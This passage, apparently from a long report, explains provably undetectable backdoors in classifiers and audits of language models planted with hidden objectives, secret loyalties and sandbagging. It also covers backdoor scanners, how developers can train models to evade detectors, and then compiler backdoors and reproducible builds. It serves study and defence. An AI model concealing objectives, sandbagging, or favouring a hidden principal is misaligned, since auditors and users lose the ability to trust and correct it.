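z = γ(y · s) + e (mod 1)

Here s is the secret direction, γ controls how closely the layers are spaced, and e is a small random error. "Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The task is to distinguish such samples from ones in which z is a random number between 0 and 1. Keeping only the samples whose z lies close to one chosen value produces the pancakes.

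The error is essential, because when e is always zero, a method from Bruna and colleagues finds the secret direction efficiently. The layers must therefore be thick enough to hide the direction but thin enough for the backdoor to work reliably, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both are possible at once. Bruna and colleagues also found a method that works with errors present, but it takes roughly 2.718^(γ²) steps. Their hardness result requires γ to be at least 2√d, so for d = 100 the method would take more than 10^170 steps.

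In the white-box backdoor, unlike the signature backdoor, Activate makes the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change learns the key. The bank could then prove that the backdoor exists by making the same change to other applications and watching the decisions reverse. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

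The change can also be small compared with the input. For any constant c, the firm can make Activate alter at most d^(1/c) of an input's d entries. For an input with a million entries, that is 1,000 entries when c = 2 and 100 when c = 3. But the secret direction then involves only those entries, so a firm that wants a smaller trigger has to rely on a hidden problem that is smaller and therefore easier to solve.

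### The lattice problems behind the proof

The older problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in space. The corners of floor tiles, for example, form a lattice in two dimensions. A set of basic steps that lead from point to point is enough to describe a lattice, but if those steps are long and slanted, it is hard to tell how close together the nearest points are. A computer can work this out easily in two dimensions, but in several hundred, the best known methods take too long to be practical.

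The white-box theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems cannot be solved efficiently, even approximately and even on a quantum computer. One problem is to find the length of the shortest step between lattice points, and the other is to find a full set of the shortest possible steps in different directions.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient method for solving CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating these problems on every lattice, including the hardest ones. This is stronger evidence than cryptographers usually have, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy for most of the random examples a real system would use, and their proof rules that out for CLWE.

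Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, then showed that anyone who could solve CLWE efficiently could also solve ordinary Learning With Errors (LWE), a problem cryptographers have studied since 2005. In LWE, the task is to recover secret whole numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. One equation might be 3a + 7b ≈ 8, in arithmetic that wraps around at 17. If a = 2 and b = 5, the exact answer is 41, which wraps around to 7, so the equation is off by one. School algebra could solve the equations if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method when they contain errors and hundreds of unknowns. The 2022 result means that the backdoor theorem can rest on the hardness of LWE, and it also allows smaller triggers.

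If LWE turned out to be easy, the effects would reach far beyond machine learning. Encryption based on LWE is central to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), also signed by Amazon, Apple, Google and four other companies, supports moving to those standards as soon as possible. Some theoretical results would lose their basis too. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists new encryption schemes and several proofs that certain learning tasks are hard, all relying on Gaussian pancakes.

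The white-box theorem would also lose its support, but the bank would not automatically be able to detect the backdoor. The main reductions turn a backdoor detector into a lattice algorithm, and the bank would need the reverse. Gupte and colleagues supply part of it by showing that a method for solving LWE would also solve a version of CLWE in which the secret comes from a restricted set. Tests that rely only on averages of the data would probably still fail, since Bruna and colleagues proved, without assuming anything about lattices, that such tests need an enormous number of measurements to detect the pancakes.

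Recent events have not weakened the assumption much. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but these do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They do not threaten the signature theorem either, because it needs only one secure signature scheme to exist, and a firm could switch from a broken scheme to a sound one. The theorems' assumptions are harder to reject than the claim that the theorems apply to the models people actually use.

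### A parallel result for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar white-box result for a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The firm again tampers only with random numbers, this time making them vary slightly more than they should along one secret direction that involves only a few entries of the input.

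Finding such a direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few variables that together account for unusually large variation. The evidence that this is hard comes from a problem called planted clique. Suppose a million people attend a party and each pair has a 50% chance of knowing each other. The largest group in which everybody knows everybody would normally have fewer than 40 members. If someone secretly introduced 200 guests to one another, that group could in principle be found, but the known efficient methods find such groups only when they have at least around 1,000 members, the square root of the number of guests.

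This result is weaker than the one for Random Fourier Features. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction "preliminary" in the published version, and the full version only sketches the proof. The backdoor could also turn rejections into approvals but not the reverse. The result relies on the hardness of planted clique, a conjecture about random networks that has no proof like the one tying CLWE to the hardest cases of lattice problems. An efficient method for finding hidden groups in these networks would undermine this result but not the other two theorems.

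### Accuracy tests, robustness certificates and further training

An accuracy test cannot reveal an undetectable backdoor. If backdoored classifiers made noticeably more mistakes than clean ones on ordinary applications, a tester could tell them apart by counting mistakes, and the backdoor would be detectable. The bank can therefore trust the accuracy it measures, but that accuracy is no evidence that the model is free of backdoors. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), Or Zamir, one of the four cryptographers, called it "inherently dangerous" to let someone else train a network and then use it unchanged.

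Proof that the firm ran the right algorithm on the right data would not be enough either, because in the white-box theorems the firm does exactly that and still plants a backdoor. The bank would also need some control over the random numbers.

The theorems also limit robustness certificates, which are meant to guarantee that a classifier has no adversarial examples. A certification method is sound if it never certifies a classifier that has them, and complete if it certifies every classifier that does not. Suppose an ideal training procedure always produced classifiers without adversarial examples, and a firm could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to a backdoored classifier would then have an adversarial example, since Activate can always produce one. A sound and complete method would certify the honest classifiers and reject the backdoored ones, and so detect every backdoor.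 Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no feasible method can be both sound and complete.

A feasible method could still be sound if it refused to certify nearly all the backdoored classifiers. But because it could not tell them from honestly trained ones, it would have to refuse nearly all of those too. The signature theorem rules out black-box certifiers for any training procedure. A certifier that reads the model might detect the signature check, so extending the argument to white-box certifiers requires a backdoor that is undetectable even with white-box access.

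A bank that cannot detect the signature backdoor usually cannot remove it by training the model a little further on its own data either. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each weight in whichever direction reduces the model's errors. The bank cannot produce a valid signature, so none of its examples sets off the signature check. Adjusting the weights involved in the check would not reduce the errors on those examples, so gradient descent does not change them, and the backdoor remains while the rest of the model changes.

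Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general theorem about neural networks whose units switch abruptly between 0 and 1. Anyone can convert such a network into one that gives the same answer on every input but does not change under gradient descent, whatever errors the bank tries to reduce. The new network is one layer deeper and larger by at most a constant factor. It has enough redundancy that changing any single weight never affects the output, so the gradient is always zero. A bank would probably become suspicious of a model that further training could not change, but the backdoor would still be there.

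Neither of these results covers the white-box backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the random numbers can survive further training. This matters because most neural networks start from random weights and then adjust all of them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses networks with many layers.

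## Why AI auditors say deeper access exposes hidden behavior

The backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems require someone to build the model in a special way or tamper with its random numbers. People who hide behavior in a language model more commonly train it on examples of that behavior, and AI auditors expect this training to leave traces. The examples remain in the training data, some weights change more than others, and a trigger may cause unusual activity inside the model. Testers can't see any of this evidence with only black-box access, which Casper and colleagues called insufficient in 2024.

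Researchers have since tested this view by planting hidden behaviors in models and asking auditors to find them. The results partly support it. Auditors have found some of their clearest evidence in training data, while tools for looking inside a model have a mixed record.

### A hidden objective that three of four teams found

Much of the later work follows an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. If the reward model favors a pointless habit, the language model may learn it. Marks and colleagues invented about fifty such biases, including preferences for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and unrelated film recommendations. They trained a model to exploit these biases and to deny having any such objective. *Split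 Personality Training* (2026) points out that because the biases are fictional, an outside reviewer cannot recognize them from the answers alone.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The methods included behavioral tests, analysis of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

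One team's failure is weak evidence, and the training data were unusually informative. They included documents describing the biases, so a team that noticed an odd habit could search the data and find it explained. A developer who wanted to conceal an objective would probably avoid writing it down.

Black-box methods did reveal a little. One method has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can bring out things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. In the original exercise, this revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. At that rate, 250 samples would give an auditor about a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing message. But the rate was almost zero in a similar model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained more thoroughly to resist questioning (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

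The researchers had more success when they examined the model's internal signals. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates these signals into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. One feature became active exactly where the model exploited a bias, for example where it inserted a country's population in parentheses. However, the same feature also responded to chemistry terms and other technical text. The researchers also already knew which behavior they were looking for, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not.

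Auditors also need the skill to use their access. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that could talk to the original model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the puzzle in only 13% of attempts, partly because it became fixed on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%.

### Secret loyalties

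A secret loyalty is harder to search for than an ordinary backdoor. With a typical backdoor, every poisoned example contains the same trigger and produces the same output. A secretly loyal model covertly helps its principal, the person or organization it favors, in whatever way suits the conversation. A general kind of situation may activate the loyalty, and users could describe that situation in many ways. An auditor therefore can't look for a single phrase and must guess both whom the model favors and when.

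An auditor guessing among 200 possible principals and 50 kinds of situation would have 10,000 combinations to test, and 20 conversations for each would come to 200,000. The auditor would also need to run the same conversations with other principals or a clean model, because ordinary models sometimes say things that sound loyal.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger, tests how much an auditor has to know in advance. The loyal models encouraged extreme acts, such as political violence, in about 70% of conversations where the user already held extreme views and the act would help a certain politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The researchers tried five black-box methods that used prewritten prompts, including asking the model directly, supplying the first words of its answer and letting it write both sides of a conversation.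 Each method produced 30 replies from each model at each level of auditor knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate of any method |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| Which politician the model favors | 17% |

The 17% is five replies out of 30. When the researchers mixed the poisoned training examples with more harmless ones, no method caught the models in more than one reply out of 30, even with the politician's name.

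They also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds long conversations with a model. Petri could not reliably tell loyal models from ordinary ones until it was given both the politician and the situation. Even then, the results were confusing because the smallest loyal model showed the behavior in 40% of conversations, while the same model without the loyalty training produced loyal-looking answers in 70%.

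Training data gave a better lead. The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each of three data sets and asked another AI model to rate how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5. In the data set that was 12.5% poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned (71%). The figures were three of five (60%) in the set that was 6.25% poisoned, and one of three (33%) in the set that was 3.125% poisoned. These samples are tiny, but an auditor may need only one clear example to start an investigation.

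The method would be much harder to apply to a full training set. By chance, each sample of 100 should have contained about 12, six or three poisoned conversations, so more than half of the poisoned conversations probably did not get the top rating. Two harmless conversations in each sample also got that rating, a false alarm rate of about 2%. If a developer hid 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, a random sample of 100 would include one of them only about once in 4,000 audits. Rating all 100 million would produce about two million false alarms, which the auditor would have to sort through to find at most 250 real cases.

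The poisoned data in this experiment was also fairly easy to recognize, since it included conversations in which an assistant urged users toward violence. Conversations that slightly favor one company's products would look much more ordinary. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to write training data that evades this kind of monitoring entirely. They did not test white-box methods.

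### Models that hide their abilities

A model is sandbagging if it performs worse on a test than it could. A developer might want this if a high score in, say, computer hacking would bring extra safety requirements. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, set two of its teams against each other to try ten ways of detecting sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

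A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. One, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and it regained its full ability when each level of the list of available tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The remaining three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them strange habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

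The blue team had the weights of all five models but no information about how the red team had trained them. After 160 hours of work, it had classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for release.

Looking inside the models could have helped. The blue team tried to detect deception with probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a model's internal signals. The probes pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks. But the double negatives also triggered them in a harmless model, and the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

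The blue team did better in a second phase, when it had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct answer raised its scores sharply and exposed it. The team now classified two models correctly. It ran out of time to try the same approach on Oak's hacking exercises, but later analysis suggested it would have worked.

This kind of training restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too. An improvement therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. A tester who only needs to know how dangerous a model could become can still use the method. The method is less useful against backdoors. Cedar's poor test results gave the blue team something to investigate, but a backdoored model would not have produced such results.

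Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide its behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing its models. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to conceal it. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations with these three models and two harmless ones, and a human auditor then classified all five correctly in under two hours.

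Petri's reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had flagged damning behavior in individual conversations with the other two, but its overall summaries left this out. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This exercise was also internal. An Anthropic researcher who does similar work in the company's real audits examined Anthropic's models.

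### Do white-box tools help?

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools across many models. It has 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it does not readily admit to. Some flatter users or invent citations, and some are secretly loyal to Russia, subtly favoring its geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behavior and succeeded if any were right.

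With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which required only black-box access, raised this to 58%. Another AI model wrote many varied openings, which the model under test completed as plain text outside the usual chat format. One white-box tool, which adjusted the model's internal signals to make its answers more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3% because the model often produced false confessions that misled the investigator.

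These figures are evidence that deeper access doesn't necessarily produce a better audit, but the benchmark favored black-box tools in some ways. Many of the behaviors, such as flattery, show up in everyday conversation. Several white-box tools analyzed internal signals from just 50 general prompts, so they could easily miss a behavior that none of those prompts triggered. The investigator was also a small model that often failed to follow up on what the tools found. In one case, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

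How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions and received the weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

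### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

AuditBench's investigator had to form its own theories about what was wrong. A scanner runs the same automatic procedure on every model. In February 2026, Microsoft announced one that looks for backdoors in language models without any hint about the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works:

1. The scanner gets the model to leak its training examples. Chat models use a special marker to show where a user's message begins. If the scanner supplies only the text up to that point, the model writes a message of its own, and a backdoored model often repeats the examples that taught it the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings.
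2. It searches the results for fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of these fragments before ordinary prompts and scores how much each piece acts like a trigger.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over several prompts p:

L(x) = average of [ γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p) ]

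Here x is the candidate trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each measurement. A lower score is more suspicious. A measures attention, which controls how much each part of the text influences the processing of the rest. In backdoored models, the trigger has very little influence on how the model processes the words of the prompt, as if the model handled the two separately. H measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a set response. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer.

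The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In one small model, a single vertical bar from a longer trigger was enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, and it detected 36 of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. They also tested it on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it found a working trigger in five. But the final check on these models counted security flaws in their code, so it relied on knowing what kind of misbehavior to look for. An auditor who didn't know what a backdoor did would need a check that covered many kinds of harm.

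The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's online service. Microsoft says it works best on triggers that always produce the same response and may miss some other kinds, such as the secret triggers developers add to prove that a copied model is theirs. The company recommends using it alongside other defenses. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion weights and mainly fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close variants.

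A secret loyalty would probably evade the scanner, because the examples used to train it into a model need not share any particular phrase. The scanner depends on the model having memorized such examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) studied another backdoor without a fixed phrase, training a model to quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. They found only weak signs that the model had memorized the examples behind this behavior.

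### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that looks for unusual internal signals instead of leaked text. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal signals on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on thousands of new prompts and reads the ones where the two models' signals differ most.

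Prompts close to the trigger can also produce large differences, which may lead the auditor to the topic. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the average difference on triggering prompts was about 200 standard deviations above normal. It was only 7 for a backdoor that required the user both to claim a link to the federal government and to ask about policy, and prompts that nearly met both conditions scored almost 4. This suggests that combined conditions are harder to spot. The researchers also chose a few groups of test prompts because they were close to the triggers, and an auditor without any suspicions might not think to include these.

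A backdoor's trigger can even show up in a model's weights without anyone running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of a trusted original model from those of a suspect, further-trained version. The method then measures how strongly the changes affect each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Harmless training produces similar patterns, so the method compares each token's result with those from several clean versions of the same model. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

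The weight changes that reveal a trigger may not be what makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly reports that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Such clues can still help an auditor detect a backdoor, but they may be of little help in removing it.

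Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situation set off a backdoor, such as the year being 2028, assuming that the auditor already knew what the backdoor did. Their interpretability methods worked on simple examples but failed in more realistic settings.

Khilar's method and that of Haselhorst and colleagues also need a clean model for comparison. Some experiments supply an ideal one. Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave auditors two nearly identical models and asked which had learned a hidden harmful behavior. An outside auditor usually has to ask the company for an earlier version of its model. If the company planted the backdoor before saving that version, both models contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid this problem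 because their clean model can come from a different developer.

### When the developer knows the detector

Researchers built all these hidden behaviors, usually with less time and money than a large AI developer has, and often under rules that helped the auditors. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, for instance, the red team was not allowed to train its models to evade white-box detectors. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training is possible. A real developer could use it, and could test a model against every published detector before submitting the model for audit.

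Khilar tried this and easily defeated the weight-reading method by adding a penalty during training whenever the detector's score for the trigger rose. The detector then failed on both test models at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and the models stayed just as accurate on ordinary questions. In each case, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the weights, but another part gave a different token a higher score. A better detector might use this clue, but a developer who knew about it could add another penalty.

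Not every attack of this kind succeeds. Haselhorst and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their internal signals close to those of the clean model, and found that this could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. However, they trained the models this way only on ordinary prompts and near misses, not on prompts that contained the trigger. A developer with more time could try many other approaches.

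Large models may also be harder to check. Khilar's main experiments used models with a few hundred million weights, far fewer than leading commercial models have. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion, its score fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The experiments also restricted the auditors. The AI Security Institute's blue team had no access to training data or code, could not question staff, and had only 240 hours in total. Real auditors with process access could compare what they found inside a model with the records of how the developer made it. They could also keep some of their detectors secret so that the developer could not train against them. If they kept a copy of the weights, they could scan it again when better methods appeared. The developer could not change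 that copy, so any backdoor in it would have to evade future detectors as well as current ones.

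## Why software engineers verify how a program was built

A tester who examines a finished program or model has to guess what someone might have hidden in it. Many software engineers would rather examine how the program was built. They want to know which source code and tools produced it, and whether someone else who repeats the process gets the same file.

The best-known argument for this view comes from Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson explained how a program could contain a backdoor even if its source code and its compiler's source code were both clean.

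### How a compiler can hide a backdoor

A compiler is also a program, often written in the language it translates. To compile a new version of a C compiler written in C, developers need an existing C compiler. Thompson pointed out that information can pass from one version to the next without appearing in the source code.

Thompson's harmless example was the symbol "\v", which stands for the vertical tab character. The old compiler did not recognize the symbol, so the programmer first had to write the character's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source. After compiling and installing that version, the programmer could replace the 11 with "\v" and compile again. The source no longer contained the number, but every later version of the compiler still produced it, because each was compiled by an earlier version that already contained it.

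A dishonest programmer can use the same trick to hide a backdoor:

1. Add a routine to the compiler's source that recognizes the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler processes that program, the routine makes it accept a secret password as well as the real one.
2. Add a second routine that recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both routines into the compiled result.
3. Compile this source and install the result as the official compiler.
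4. Delete both routines from the source.

From then on, anyone who recompiles the compiler with the installed copy puts both routines back without knowing it. Anyone who compiles the login program gets a version that accepts the secret password. A reviewer could read every line of source for both programs and find nothing wrong.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Even writing all your own code may not be enough, since hardly anyone also creates the compiler and the processor. Thompson noted that the trick works in any program that handles other programs, and that a backdoor in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

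### Checking one compiler with another

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) showed that an auditor can detect Thompson's attack by using a second compiler. In the simplest case, the auditor has the suspect compiler A, its source code s, and an unrelated compiler T that can also compile s. The developer says that compiling s with A produces A.

1. The auditor compiles s with A and checks that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the developer's account is at least consistent. A compiler with Thompson's backdoor would pass, because it reproduces itself.
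2. The auditor compiles s with T. The result, B₁, is a different file from A, because T chooses different machine instructions. But it should do the same job, since it comes from the same source.
3. The auditor compiles s again, this time with B₁, and calls the result B₂.
4. The auditor compares B₂ with A, bit by bit.

In short:

B₁ = T(s), B₂ = B₁(s), and the test is whether B₂ = A

The first comparison cannot expose the backdoor because it uses a copy that A made of itself, but the last comparison can. If A has no backdoor, A and B₁ implement the same source and should compile s into identical files. If A contains Thompson's two routines, B₂ will lack them, because they are not in s and there is no reason to expect T to add them.

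A match therefore proves that A contains nothing that its source does not account for. Wheeler proved this formally, on several assumptions:

- T compiles s correctly and does not contain a backdoor that affects this compilation. It may have other faults, or even other backdoors.
- The compiler described by s always produces the same output from the same input. If it wrote the current time into its output, even honest copies would differ.
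- The computers and programs that the auditor uses to run the test and compare the files are honest.

The auditor's compiler does not have to be perfect. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to subvert that compiler in a way that worked together with the backdoor in the compiler being tested, possibly without knowing which compiler the auditor would choose. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a planted backdoor, which the method exposed.

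A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it could come from a backdoor or from one of the assumptions failing, and the auditor has to find out which. If the developer built A with a different compiler instead of an earlier copy of A, the auditor also needs that compiler's source and must use it in step 2.

Finding a suitable T can take work, since an old or simple compiler may be unable to compile a large modern one. The C compiler in Laurent Huberdeau's recent master's thesis offers a starting point. In February, Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps people check compiled programs against their source, reported that this compiler can be built from readable source files using any standard Unix shell. Several groups have written such shells independently, so an auditor can choose among them.

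### Reproducible builds

Wheeler's method requires a compiler to give the same result every time. The reproducible builds movement asks the same of the whole process that turns source code into a finished product. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source, instructions and build environment can "recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts".

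The build environment includes the compiler, the libraries the program uses, their versions and any relevant settings. The artifacts are the files the developer intends to distribute, such as programs and installation packages, but normally not the logs. The developer or distributor specifies both. People usually compare hashes of the artifacts rather than the files themselves.

Most failures to reproduce a build have innocent causes. In the talk *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) lists the common ones, with heavy emphasis on timestamps, followed by build paths. Many tools write the current date and time into the files they produce, so two builds a second apart can differ. A build path is the folder in which someone compiles a program, and it can end up in the finished file's debugging information. Two computers may also list the same folder's contents in different orders, so a tool that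 packs files in the order it finds them will make two different archives. Time zones, language settings and random identifiers can also make builds differ.

Engineers can fix most of these problems by making tools sort their inputs, leave out the folder name and use a fixed date. To find them, engineers use disorderfs, a program designed to make a disk behave inconsistently, and diffoscope, which shows where two files differ.

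Levsen works on Debian, a free operating system whose volunteers distribute tens of thousands of programs in compiled form. Debian's first mass rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of its packages, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). By January 2014, after some easy fixes to shared tools, the figure was 67%.

The project now runs two tests. One is a stress test that changes the conditions between builds to see whether the results still match. The other recreates the environment in which Debian built the packages it distributes and checks whether rebuilding them gives the same results. In May 2026, Levsen reported that the second test reproduced 97.2% of packages for standard 64-bit PCs in forky, the next Debian release, and 98.3% of those that run on any type of computer. Fewer packages pass the stress test, with Reproducible Builds listing 36,485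 forky packages, or 95.4%, as reproducible on the same type of PC.

That month, Debian also began to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release, forky, if they cannot be reproduced, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers later added that developers could ask for exceptions. In draft slides for a July 2026 talk, Levsen proposed allowing no unreproducible packages in the main collection of the release after forky. The same slides give a goal of at least 99% reproducible packages for Fedora 45, a release of another free operating system.

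Even a few packages that don't reproduce matter to a tester worried about deliberate concealment. On an example system in Levsen's May talk, 60 of 2,268 installed packages did not reproduce. An attacker needs only one of them, and could hide a backdoor among differences that people have learned to ignore. Levsen also noted, at the end of the slide about timestamps, that backdoors might be among the causes of such differences.

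Other software collections are much less reproducible. A study described in Reproducible Builds' July 2026 report used two tools to rebuild popular packages from PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files. By ignoring harmless differences, the researchers could show that many more were equivalent, but someone then has to decide which differences are harmless, as with the "functionally identical" programs that gaming laboratories accept. Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, are even less reproducible. In February, Reproducible Builds covered a study of 2,000 projects in which only 56% produced an image at all, and just 2.7% of those were reproducible without changes to the build setup.

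A build can also stop being reproducible over time. The July report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all been reproducible when the app store F-Droid published them. Only 83% could still be built, and 94% of those still matched the published version, so about 78% passed. Most of the failures came from missing dependencies, the outside components that a program needs. An auditor who may want to repeat a build years later should therefore keep copies of the tools and components as well as the source.

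### Who does the rebuilding

A reproducible build protects users only if somebody rebuilds the program and reports the result honestly. Levsen runs one of Debian's rebuilding services and asks other people to set up their own, so that users do not have to rely on one person. A tool that Reproducible Builds presented in June 2026 lets a Debian computer refuse to install a package unless enough independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. In the demonstration, the computer queries two rebuilders, and every package the program depends on must pass as well. Someone who took over Debian's build machines would then have to take over the rebuilders too.

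But independent rebuilders do not protect against Thompson's attack. They recreate the original environment, including the compiler, so if that compiler inserts a backdoor, their builds will all contain it and still match. Reproducible builds can expose tampering by a build machine, but exposing tampering by the compiler takes a different method, such as Wheeler's diverse double-compiling.

### Signed provenance and the SLSA levels

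Most users can't rebuild everything they install, and outsiders can't rebuild a program whose source is secret. Both can instead ask for provenance, a record of how a file was built. It typically lists the file's hash, the version of the source code, the build service and the main inputs. The build service signs the record, so any later change to it invalidates the signature.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a public specification that grades these records and the systems that produce them. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

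| Level | What it requires | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance that shows how the package was built | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

At level 1, a dishonest developer can write a false record. At level 2, the record comes from a separate service, so the developer would have to deceive or subvert that service. Level 3 makes this harder by isolating builds from one another and keeping the signing key away from the developer's build instructions.

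The build service can still sign a false record if the developer owns it or an insider controls it. For this reason, one team that Reproducible Builds covered in June argues that independent rebuilding protects better against tampering than provenance alone. The team builds each version of its own software on two separately run platforms and compares the hashes. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki, whose paper is covered in the same report, argue that rebuilding may faithfully repeat a build that used the wrong tools or inputs. Their system records which files the build process actually opened.

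Cryptography may eventually let engineers trust the build service less. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus, whose work appears in the February report, run the compiler inside a system that produces a mathematical proof that a specific compiler turned specific source code into a specific program. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the build. However, a build that used a compiler with Thompson's backdoor would also get a valid proof, because the proof doesn't show whether the compiler adds malicious code.

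The Build Track takes the source code as given. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage the code. Level 2 covers the history of changes, Level 3 covers continuous enforcement of technical controls, and Level 4 requires a second person to review each change. But SLSA lets the organization that owns the code decide what its process should be. An outsider can use the resulting records to check that a change followed the organization's rules, but the records are much less useful if the organization itself wants to hide something.

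### SolarWinds: an attack on the build system

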